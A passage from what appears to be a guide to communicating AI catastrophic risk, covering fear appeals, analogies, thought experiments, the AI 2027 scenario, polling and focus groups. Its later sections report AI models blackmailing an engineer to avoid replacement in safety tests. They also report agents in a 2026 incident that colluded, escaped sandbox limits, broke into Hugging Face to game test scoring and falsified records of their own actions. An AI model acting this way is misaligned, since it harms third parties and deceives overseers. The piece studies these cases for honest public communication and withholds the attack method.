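These difficulties may help explain why fear appeals seem to work less well on public problems than on private ones. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.55 for cancer and 0.27 for smoking, but only 0.06 for environmental and social topics. The 0.06 figure comes from 11 comparisons, however, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between topics.

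Communicators can't remove these obstacles, but they can ask for a response with fewer uncertain steps. "Stop the AI race" depends on several governments, and it isn't obvious where to start. A caller can try "Get your representative to say publicly whether AI companies should have to pass independent safety tests" this week, and will find out whether it worked. The table above also gives some reason to prefer a single action to a lasting commitment. Communicators who only want support for a policy have an easier task, since their audience needs to believe the policy would help but doesn't have to act.

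### Rewriting a warning

Here is a typical short warning, written for this example:

> AI companies are racing to build machines smarter than any human. Nobody knows how to control them. If they succeed, everyone could die.

The threat is severe and includes the reader, but the only hint about efficacy is that nobody knows what to do. A version for American readers could keep the threat and add a response:

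> AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, and they don't yet know how to keep such systems under control. If they lose control, everyone could die. Congress can make that less likely. In safety tests, AI models have already resorted to blackmail. Congress could require independent experts to test the most powerful systems before companies put them to use, much as new drugs need approval before they can be sold. Tests won't catch every danger, but they give people a chance to stop a dangerous system in time. Call your representative this week and ask, "Will you vote to require independent safety tests for the most powerful AI?"

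This version keeps the danger as serious as before, since nothing in the research suggests that a communicator must hide it. The word "yet" leaves open the possibility of a solution. The blackmail example makes the threat more concrete and supports the proposed response by showing that tests can reveal dangerous behavior. The comparison with drugs gives readers a familiar model of how the rule would work, and the final sentence tells them exactly what to say.

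The phrase "before companies put them to use" also matters, because a rule that applied only before public release would not help if a system escaped while a company was using it internally. Even the stricter rule might come too late if a system escaped during training, so a speaker who considers that the main danger should also ask for safeguards during development.

Admitting that tests will miss some dangers makes testing sound less effective, but it is accurate, because a capable system might behave well during a test and differently afterward. A critic could also easily discredit a promise of safety. A speaker who doesn't believe testing would help should propose something else, because it is manipulative to frighten people and then offer them a remedy one doesn't believe in.

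The rewrite is also several times longer than the original, so a comparison of the two could not show whether any difference came from the response or from the added length. A fair test would add a third version, equal in length to the rewrite, that uses the extra space to describe the danger in more detail. It should also count how many people make the call.

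## Explaining by analogy and thought experiment

Persuasive analogies often work by naming something familiar and letting listeners fill in how it causes harm and which remedy usually follows. For example, comparing AI safety tests with drug approval conveys how harm could happen (a company sells a product before anyone knows what it does) and how to prevent it (make the company show that the product is safe first). This saves a lot of explaining, but listeners also carry over the parts of the analogy that don't fit.

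The choice of comparison can favor one policy before anyone discusses evidence. *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, gives data as an example. People who call data "oil" treat it as belonging to whoever extracts it, while people who compare it to labor think it belongs to the people who generate it.

Maas lists 55 ways of describing AI, many of which don't sound like comparisons. "Black box" draws attention to how little people understand a system, but it can hide the decisions its developers made. "Product" suggests product safety law, which tends to miss risks that arise during development. Comparing AI to drugs has the same weakness.

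### Do metaphors change what people want done?

The best-known evidence comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), in which 485 students read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. One version called crime a wild beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city, but the statistics were identical. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or tougher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others wanted social reforms, such as better schools. These proposals resembled the remedies a separate group had suggested for a real beast (catch it, then cage or kill it) and a real virus (find the source and stop the spread).

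In a second experiment, the reports differed by only one word, and 71% of the beast group favored enforcement, compared with 54% of the virus group. The gap disappeared when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, so the word seems to matter only when it describes crime. The metaphor also influenced which information people wanted to look into, but only if it came at the start of the report. Few people recognized the metaphor's influence. In the first experiment, 3% named it as the part of the report that influenced them most, while most pointed to the crime figures.

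Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect. They added a group that read "crime is a problem", and in some versions they removed other phrases that might support the metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". The metaphor made no significant difference in any of their four experiments, the largest of which had 1,026 participants. In two of the experiments, they also asked for people's views beforehand, and found that reading about crime moved people toward enforcement whichever word they saw.

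Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one answer option had changed. Both teams had counted neighborhood watch programs as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, 35 people rated these programs 59 on average in 2011, but 242 people rated them 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then combined data from Steen's largest experiment with data from a new one of their own. When they counted neighborhood watch as enforcement, the virus group seemed to favor enforcement more, the opposite of the original finding. When they counted it as reform, the original effect returned, but the difference was only 34% against 30%. The combined data are weak evidence for either side because the direction of the effect depends on how one answer is coded.

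Another new experiment, with 521 people, avoided the problem by offering only street patrols or school reform. In the beast group, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% in the virus group, a gap less than half the original. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a significant result, but they tested whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. A direct comparison of the two groups, based on the published percentages, suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve. Political party mattered much more, with Republicans 22 percentage points more likely than Democrats to choose patrols.

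*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, a meta-analysis, found that metaphors changed attitudes slightly more than literal language did (r = 0.07, or d of about 0.14). The correlation reached 0.42 when a message used a single, new metaphor early on to describe something familiar. AI takeover is unfamiliar to most people, so speakers shouldn't expect an effect that large. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion*, a review of 109 studies, found that scholars who analyze political language typically report strong effects, but that experiments produce different results. This is a reason to be careful with historical claims that a metaphor shaped a policy, including some that Maas collects.

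Researchers have barely tested analogies for AI risk. The "Doomsday" packet in Hou and colleagues' experiment said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, but this was a small part of a long text, so its effect is unknown. AI Impacts' argument that AI could dominate humans as humans dominate animals came in the middle of its ranking, but the ranking is unreliable. Communicators therefore have better reason to choose an analogy for how accurately it explains the danger than for how persuasive it might be.

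### Four common comparisons

Each comparison in the table fits part of the problem.

| Comparison | What matches AI | What doesn't match | Policy it suggests | Wrong inference it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The stakes are catastrophic, and few organizations can build the most powerful systems | AI has many everyday uses, private companies lead its development, and people can copy software | International inspections and control of key materials | AI is harmless until someone decides to use it as a weapon |
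| Pandemics | Harm can start small and cross borders, so a late response costs more | A virus doesn't make plans | Early warning, laboratory safety rules and emergency plans | A visible outbreak will come first and leave time to respond |
| Climate change | Companies and countries gain from an activity that endangers everyone | Scientists can measure warming and agree on its main cause | A treaty, limits on the activity and an international scientific panel | The harm will be gradual, and experts agree about it |
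| Tobacco | Companies profit from the product and fund research into its dangers | Researchers can count deaths from smoking, and AI leaders publicly warn about their own products | Independent research, legal liability and warning labels | People can protect themselves by quitting |

The pandemic comparison has an extra problem, because AI could also help someone cause a real pandemic. A speaker who mentions both may leave listeners unsure whether AI resembles a virus or could be used to make one.

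#### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear comparison is common in writing on AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Some propose controlling advanced computer chips much as governments control uranium. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones, so they are easier for governments to restrict than ideas or data.

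The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is limited partly because AI models can be copied. A stolen warhead is only one weapon, but someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves) can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Hatz notes that publishing a model's weights has no direct nuclear equivalent, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

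AI's general usefulness causes more trouble with a lay audience. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may find the comparison to nuclear weapons absurd, because those weapons have no everyday use. A speaker can avoid this by comparing only the most powerful future systems to nuclear weapons.

People who make the comparison often propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Critics in Hatz's review argue that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules, that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. The blog Making Science Public (2024) quotes the objection that nuclear-style rules would shield technology companies from competition without stopping anyone from building powerful AI.

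Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even where the comparison doesn't fit. It gives scholars a vocabulary for rivalry between states, shows them which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals seem less strange. For example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the plan failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve American dominance. This is a good defense for a book chapter, which has room to explain the differences, but an audience that hears "AI is like nuclear weapons" in a two-minute interview hears only about the similarity.

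The bomb analogy has a more basic flaw when applied to loss of control, because a warhead has no goals and does not resist being dismantled. It fits misuse much better. The analogy can also suggest that a country is safer if it builds the technology first, which would be false if the builder can't control it. "Briefing policymakers and security officials" covers how the language of an arms race affects that audience.

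A nuclear power station is often a better comparison for loss of control than a nuclear bomb. A reactor accident can harm many people without anyone intending it, and modern safety regulation expects operators to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit. Speakers who use a nuclear analogy should therefore say whether they mean the bomb or the reactor.

#### Tobacco

The tobacco comparison explains why the public shouldn't rely on a company to judge its own product. For decades, cigarette makers publicly disputed that smoking causes cancer, although their own scientists had evidence that it does.

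AI companies also profit from a product that may be dangerous, but some of their leaders talk openly about the danger. In a November 2025 interview, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for heavier regulation of AI and said he was uncomfortable with a few companies making the decisions, according to Fortune (2025). CBS News reports that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks for business reasons, but he says his concerns are genuine.

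Asking for regulation doesn't prove good faith. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, and rivals complained that the law would protect its market share. Companies can also change what they say as their interests change. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to go public. But by September both men were calling for slower AI development, which is hard to imagine from a cigarette company in the 1960s.

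A suspicious listener can make the tobacco comparison fit whatever a company does, by treating executives' denials of the danger as concealment and their admissions as advertising. Used this way, the comparison is not evidence of whether the danger is real. Amodei blames AI's poor reputation on a general distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. A speaker who encourages that distrust may lead listeners to doubt honest warnings too.

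Listeners may also ask why executives would build something that could kill them. The tobacco comparison doesn't explain this, because cigarette executives don't have to smoke. The speaker needs to add that each company expects its rivals to go ahead anyway, so stopping alone would cost it money without removing the danger. The comparison is safest when used only to argue that companies shouldn't be the sole judges of their own products. That argument holds whether executives deny the risk or warn about it.

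### Five thought experiments

A thought experiment uses an invented case, in which everything else is simple, to make one premise of an argument easier to see. Listeners often mistake the invented case for a prediction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximizer thought experiment in 2003. In it, a superintelligent system whose main goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The story illustrates the premise that a system can be extremely capable and still pursue a goal that people find worthless. It doesn't show that anyone would build a system with one unlimited goal, or that training tends to produce such systems.

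People who take the paperclip story as a forecast object that no company would be so careless. Others think the machine must be stupid, because anything clever would realize that paperclips are pointless. They assume that intelligence brings human values with it, which is the idea the story is meant to question. A speaker can respond by asking whether a brilliant chess program would ever decide that chess is pointless.

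Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has complained that the meaning of the paperclip story changed. In the popular version, people ask for paperclips and get far too many, so the mistake lies in the goal they chose. Yudkowsky says the original lesson was that developers could choose a sensible goal and still end up with a system that pursues something arbitrary, such as making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Listeners aren't solely responsible for the change, since Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that runs a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. More careful instructions might solve the problem in the popular version, but they wouldn't help if training fails to give a system the goal its developers chose.

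Stories about badly worded wishes illustrate how hard it is to state everything one cares about. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found he couldn't eat. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was already using similar tales to warn about machines in the 1960s. These stories don't show that an AI system would take a request literally, or that its users couldn't withdraw it. Listeners tend to picture a stupid or spiteful genie and conclude that people only need to word their requests better.

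Chatbots have made this story less convincing. If someone asks a chatbot for help getting rich, it will assume they still want to eat. A reader who commented on AI Impacts' list of arguments pointed out that AI models learn from human writing and already have a sophisticated understanding of human motivations, which the reader thought was unlikely to change.

The usual reply is that understanding a goal is different from having it. A con artist may know exactly what a victim wants and use that knowledge to steal. Similarly, a system could understand that its developers want honesty, but if training rewarded it for seeming honest, it might learn to seem honest only when someone could check.

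This reply shows that understanding a goal isn't enough to make a system pursue it, but it doesn't show that training will fail. Understanding may even make training easier, because developers can describe what they want in ordinary language. The objection therefore defeats the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe by misreading instructions, but leaves open whether a system will pursue the goals it understands. The Midas story illustrates misread instructions, so it is a poor choice for a communicator who worries that AI will understand our goals and not pursue them.

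**Evolution and human desires.** Natural selection favored traits that helped our ancestors leave more descendants. It gave people a desire for sex and sweet food, but many of them now use contraception and drink diet soda. People can understand what evolution selected for without making it their goal. The example illustrates how a process that rewards one result can produce a creature that wants something else.

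The evolution analogy does not establish how closely AI training resembles evolution. Developers can choose the training examples, inspect a system partway through and correct it, while evolution has no foresight. Humans also haven't completely departed from what evolution selected for, since there are more than eight billion of us. Some listeners conclude that AI will evolve a survival instinct by itself, and others reject human evolution. For these listeners, explainers can use a school example instead. If a school rewards students only for their test scores, some will learn to pass tests without learning the subject.

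Skeptics often ask exactly how an AI system would defeat humanity, and one response is an analogy to chess. Someone playing against a far better player can't predict the winning moves but can predict that they will lose. Similarly, a warning about AI can be reasonable without a detailed account of the attack.

The chess analogy doesn't show that an AI system would be playing against us, which is the more controversial claim. Chess also gives both sides equal pieces. A strong player who starts without a queen and both rooks may lose to a weaker one, and people would start with control of the power stations, the armies and the off switch. The analogy can suggest malice, because an opponent wants to beat us. It can also reassure people for the wrong reason, since computers have beaten the best human players for decades without hurting anyone.

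**Humans and gorillas.** The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses gorillas to show how a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one. Gorillas depend on human decisions about forests and hunting, although most people wish them no harm. The analogy does not show that AI systems will have goals of their own that conflict with ours. Gorillas also had no influence over what humans would be like, whereas people design and train AI.

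AI Impacts lists further objections to the analogy. Humans may dominate other animals because they store and share knowledge through culture, rather than because each person is clever. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't dominate them. AI systems can share knowledge too, and much faster than people can, so the first objection is less reassuring than it seems. Some listeners conclude from the example that AI will protect people as people protect gorillas. A speaker can answer that gorillas are endangered despite that protection.

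If an audience keeps hearing malice in these stories, a corporation may work better than an animal or a genie. AI Impacts includes the objection that arguments about powerful agents with conflicting goals would also apply to corporations, which haven't destroyed humanity. One commenter replied that some corporations could be that dangerous if nobody kept them in check, and gave the example of leaded gasoline, which companies sold for profit despite signs that it was harmful. The companies had no wish to poison children, so the example shows how pursuing a goal can cause harm without hatred. It also suggests outside oversight as the remedy. The analogy is limited because corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, alert the public or go to prison.

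### Choosing a comparison and checking it

A speaker should first write down the one point they want to make, in a sentence that contains no comparison, such as "Developers should have to show that a powerful AI system is safe before they run it, because they may lose control of it even if they mean no harm." If the sentence has to make two unrelated points, the speaker should explain each one separately.

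The next step is to look for something familiar whose danger has the same cause and remedy. A nuclear weapon is a poor match because someone has to use it, and so is tobacco, because its harm is already well measured. A nuclear power station matches on both cause and remedy. It also helps to ask a few audience members to complete the phrase "AI is like", as Cheng and colleagues did, because someone who answers "a friend" may need a different starting point from someone who answers "a thief".

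The speaker should then state where the comparison stops working:

> Before a nuclear power station can start up, its operator has to show that it is safe. The most powerful AI systems should have to meet the same standard. However, engineers know how a reactor works and can calculate many of the ways it might fail, whereas nobody can yet do that for these AI systems.

Here the limit makes caution seem more reasonable, but it also raises a problem for the proposal, because developers may be unable to provide the proof. A speaker should be ready to say what happens then, for example that the company would have to wait. The comparison belongs near the beginning, since the crime metaphor affected what people wanted to investigate only when it came first. One comparison is usually enough. A talk that moves from reactors to cigarettes to gorillas suggests several causes and remedies, and listeners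 may remember the wrong ones.

Finally, the speaker should ask a few people from the intended audience to explain the message back. Good questions are "What could go wrong?", "Why would it happen?" and "What should anyone do about it?" These are more informative than asking whether the comparison helped, since readers of the crime reports rarely noticed the metaphor's influence. If people answer that terrorists might steal the AI or that a data center might explode, they have applied the wrong features of a reactor to AI, and the speaker should change the wording or choose another comparison.

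## Making the risk concrete with scenarios, demonstrations and incidents

An analogy compares AI danger with something familiar, but listeners still have to imagine the danger itself. A communicator can make it concrete with a scenario (a story of how a catastrophe might unfold), a laboratory demonstration in which an AI system misbehaves, or a real incident. A scenario can follow events all the way to catastrophe, but the events are invented. A demonstration shows real AI behavior in an artificial situation. An incident really happened, but no AI incident so far has come close to a catastrophe.

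### How stories persuade

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". An absorbed reader's attention, feelings and mental images focus on the events, which leaves little attention for questioning the story. In experiments published in 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a girl in a shopping mall. More absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need more supervision. Labeling the story as fact or fiction made little difference, so labeling a story about AI as a scenario may not stop readers from treating it as evidence.

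A 2014 meta-analysis of 76 articles by Tom van Laer and colleagues found that readers who were absorbed in a story felt more emotion, criticized it less and agreed with it more. But people who already share a story's outlook may get absorbed in it more easily. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard is better evidence that stories change minds, because it measured the effect of seeing a story rather than of being absorbed in one. Its results convert to effect sizes of about 0.35 for beliefs and intentions and 0.39 for attitudes.

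A story doesn't always persuade better than a plain argument. Across 61 studies, Traci Freling and colleagues (2020) found that anecdotes persuaded better when the threat was severe or personal, and statistics did better when people felt less involved. An AI catastrophe would be severe, but many people don't feel personally threatened by it, so it's unclear which result applies. The closest evidence is the climate experiment, in which imagining a preventable bad future raised intentions to act more than any other intervention tested.

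### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Every detail in a story is one more thing that has to come true. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Each step looks likely, but the whole story has about a one-in-three chance of being right. A sixth step would lower that to 26%. Readers tend to feel that added detail makes the story more likely, because each detail explains how the next event could happen.

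In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that professional forecasters can give a detailed scenario a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended, and gave an average of 0.47%. Both averages can't be right, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

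Skeptics can make the reverse mistake by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one story and concluding that catastrophe is unlikely. A story describes only one route. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 33% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Real routes share causes, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be higher than for any single route. Some steps in the story may also be unnecessary for catastrophe. A system that steals money in the story might do just as much damage without stealing any.

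### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an AI catastrophe, appeared in April 2025. It came from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before. The story follows a fictional American company month by month as AI systems take over its research. By late 2027 they are far more capable than people, and one is misaligned. Readers then choose between two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and regains control.

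The group wanted to start a debate, and thought a specific forecast would make it easier for critics to say where they disagreed. The group ran about 25 exercises in which people acted out how events might go. The scenario reached readers whom technical papers rarely reach, including Vice President JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* accepts that *AI 2027* got attention but argues that it feels unrealistic to the public because people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two, so a reader who expects steady growth will find the second year absurd. The research behind this argument is about exponential growth in general. Nobody seems to have tested whether *AI 2027* persuades readers better or worse than an ordinary essay.

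Critics attacked both the story and the forecast. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist skeptical of many claims about AI, argued that the story requires so many uncertain steps that the whole sequence is unlikely, which is known as the conjunction problem. A physicist who writes as "titotal" examined the model behind the dates and found that one assumed growth curve produced rapid progress almost regardless of the starting figures. The group acknowledged some of the errors and changed the model.

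The dates also moved. The group had called 2027 the single most likely year, but its members' median estimates were already later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, and a month later the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had. Forecasters should revise their estimates as they learn more, and progress can also be faster than expected. But a year in the title makes any delay look like a refutation, even though the argument for catastrophic risk doesn't depend on the year. Someone retelling the story can leave the dates out.

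### A blackmail test and its headline

A demonstration avoids part of this problem, because an AI system really did what the communicator describes. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of its model Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when it read that the new system shared its values, the model threatened in 84% of runs to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. In June, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in a similar situation, and two of them used blackmail in 96% of runs.

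The researchers had arranged the May test so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had more options, it usually emailed pleas to managers instead. With so few emails, the compromising facts were also hard to miss. In the June study, models that faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals didn't blackmail anyone. Anthropic said it knew of no such behavior in real use.

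The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", left out that the company was fictional and that the model had only two choices. It suggested that anyone who tries to switch the system off can expect a threat. The article did mention the two choices, but many people read only the headline.

The percentages are easy to misread too:

chance of blackmail in ordinary use = chance that such a situation arises × chance of blackmail if it does

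The test measured only how often blackmail occurred once such a situation had arisen. If the situation arose once in a million uses, a 96% rate would mean about one case of blackmail per million uses.

Some critics think these tests reveal very little. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared them to studies from the 1970s in which researchers claimed to have taught apes language. Those studies relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and described the animals in human terms. AI models have also learned from many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, so a test that resembles one may show only that a model can continue the plot.

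The usual reply is that engineers stage car crashes too, because it is better to find a failure in a laboratory than on the road. A blackmail email would do the same harm whether or not the system was playing a role. In the June study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that it was only playing a role, although the runs may have differed in other ways.

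A staged test can disprove the belief that AI does only what someone tells it to do, because one clear counterexample is enough, but it can't show how often a system will misbehave in ordinary use. The statement "In safety tests, AI models have resorted to blackmail" is accurate, but a speaker who has time should add that the researchers had left the models few other options.

### The Hugging Face break-in

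In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 exercises, and most of the exercises the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

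The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

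The agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for answers. The agents had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack gained them nothing. Some recognized that the attack was probably unauthorized and continued anyway, and at least one refused to take part.

The table compares the incident with the argument for loss of control.

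| Step in the argument | What happened | What the incident doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| A system pursues a goal its developers didn't intend | Agents tried to fool the scoring instead of solving the exercises | That AI systems have lasting goals outside a test |
| It has the means to act on that goal | Agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took over a research cluster at OpenAI | That they could control weapons or power grids |
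| It evades correction | Agents worked out how to falsify records of their own actions, and did so on a small scale | That they would resist being switched off, since they were trying to deceive the scoring system |
| Its operators can't stop it | OpenAI began stopping the tests eight days after the attack started, and connected its agents to the attack a day later | A permanent loss of control |

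OpenAI's own mistakes also contributed. A team there had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. News reports that focused on a rogue machine could obscure these mistakes. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026) said a model "went rogue". Forlini (2026) used the same word in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, though she also pointed out what OpenAI had not disclosed. "Rogue" may make readers think of a machine that turned against its makers, but the agents were cheating on a test.

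Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reported in July that researchers played the attack down as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Even if better defenses would have stopped it, the attack could still be a "warning shot", as OpenAI described it, because nobody ordered it. Rowe (2026), in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*, reports that OpenAI expects such attacks to become more common.

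### How focus groups reacted

Engagious, a research firm, tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds of dial tests. In the first, on July 28 and 29, 2026, it tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The section "Choosing who delivers the warning" covers the distrust of company leaders.

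For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" among both conservatives and liberals, who no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering. The firm had not expected to need a real example, because it thought starting with present harms would be enough to make catastrophe believable.

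A real example probably helps because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of a case. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes a similar point about *The Day After*, a nuclear war film whose viewers knew that real cities had been bombed. This habit can also mislead them, since one memorable break-in is little evidence of how often AI agents attack anyone.

The focus groups are weak evidence that the incident caused the change. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and its summary gives no group sizes, scores or sponsor. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is "dehumanizing" and acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The acknowledgment might have made the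 warning more believable even without the break-in, or it might have encouraged people to picture a film robot.

Engagious also didn't test the script's account of the break-in against a rebuttal. Its summary of the opposing message describes only optimistic claims about health, food, the economy and education. A critic would point out that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and set some impossible exercises. People might still find the account persuasive after hearing that, but AI Impacts' results suggest testing this first.

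A better experiment would give everyone the second script and randomly vary only whether it describes the break-in, the executives' warnings or a laboratory test. It would also need enough participants to compare conservatives' reactions with liberals'.

### Did the break-in change public opinion?

If news of the break-in persuaded people the way the script seemed to, polls might show a rise in concern after July 21, when OpenAI disclosed its role. The table gives the closest available comparisons.

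| Question | Before the break-in | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in daily life? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | March 2026: about the same as in September | September 2026: 53% more harm |
| Are you concerned about AI ending humanity? (YouGov) | 2023: 42% of liberals, 45% of conservatives | September 2026: 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Are you angry about AI? (Rutgers University) | Late 2024: 19% | August 2026: 30% |

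Quinnipiac's comparison covers the shortest period and shows almost no change, but its question about daily life could easily miss a rise in fear of catastrophe. For the other two questions, the surveys were so far apart that most of the change could have come before the break-in. YouGov had already found growing concern about human extinction during 2025. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) is based on a survey that ended on June 28, about two weeks before the attack.

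Comparing results from different pollsters would be a worse way to judge the break-in's effect. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was lower in the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported than in the May poll by YouGov (2026). Taken literally, that would mean the break-in had reassured people.

Company leaders had also issued new warnings by mid-September, before the later polls were taken. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of such warnings too. It is impossible to tell from these polls how much of any rise came from the incident rather than the warnings.

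If news of the break-in had affected conservatives across the country as the script affected those in the focus groups, more than 44% of them would probably have been concerned about extinction in September. Many people may never have heard a clear account of the incident, since most of Engagious' participants hadn't heard of it weeks after it became public. Conservatives' concern could instead have fallen before July and then recovered, but that explanation is less simple. A communicator shouldn't assume that an audience knows about an incident just because it was in the news.

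### What a fair account must contain

An account of a demonstration or incident should answer the questions a skeptical listener would ask after looking it up:

- What had people asked the system to do, and what did it do instead?
- Which conditions were artificial, and which safeguards were missing?
- How often did it happen, and what happened when the conditions changed?
- What harm resulted, and how did it end?
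- Who investigated, and what could they see?
- Which part of the argument for catastrophe does it support?

Who investigates matters because companies control most of the evidence. METR accepted no payment for its investigation, but its team spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report. To read the records, the team also relied on AI tools that it described as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what a thorough investigation would need, including permission to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data.

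Speakers should also separate findings from opinions about them. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A speaker can quote that as one well-informed person's view, but not as a finding of METR's investigation.

A fair account can still be short:

> In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It had reduced the usual safeguards, and some of the exercises turned out to be impossible. Hundreds of agents tried to cheat. Without being told to, they got onto the internet, which they weren't allowed to do, and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI took more than a week to notice that something was wrong and begin stopping the tests. The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score, not to hurt anyone. But they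 ignored the limits their developers had set, and a more capable system that did the same could be much harder to stop. This account comes from OpenAI and from outside investigators who saw many of its records.

This version leaves out how the agents got in because listeners don't need to know and the details could help an attacker (see "Checking a message for honesty and dangerous detail"). It mentions the reduced safeguards and impossible exercises early so that a critic can't accuse the speaker of hiding them. The word "could" marks the comparison with a more capable system as the speaker's inference.

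Speakers should recheck the facts before each use. Engagious finished its focus groups on August 20, six days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so a script from that month may already need correcting.

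## Stating probabilities and expert disagreement

Listeners who accept that people could lose control of AI usually want to know how likely a catastrophe is. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave the ten-year time span in its headline, but CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* did not. Someone who saw only the CBS headline might think the figure covered the whole century, which would make the yearly risk about ten times smaller. The word "could" is also ambiguous, because the figure might be the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone or the chance that it does.

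### What a probability has to specify

A clear estimate specifies the outcome, the condition, the time span, who made it and how much the answers vary. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of AI experts for predictions every few months, and in May and June 2026 it asked about catastrophe. Using the results in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a speaker could say:

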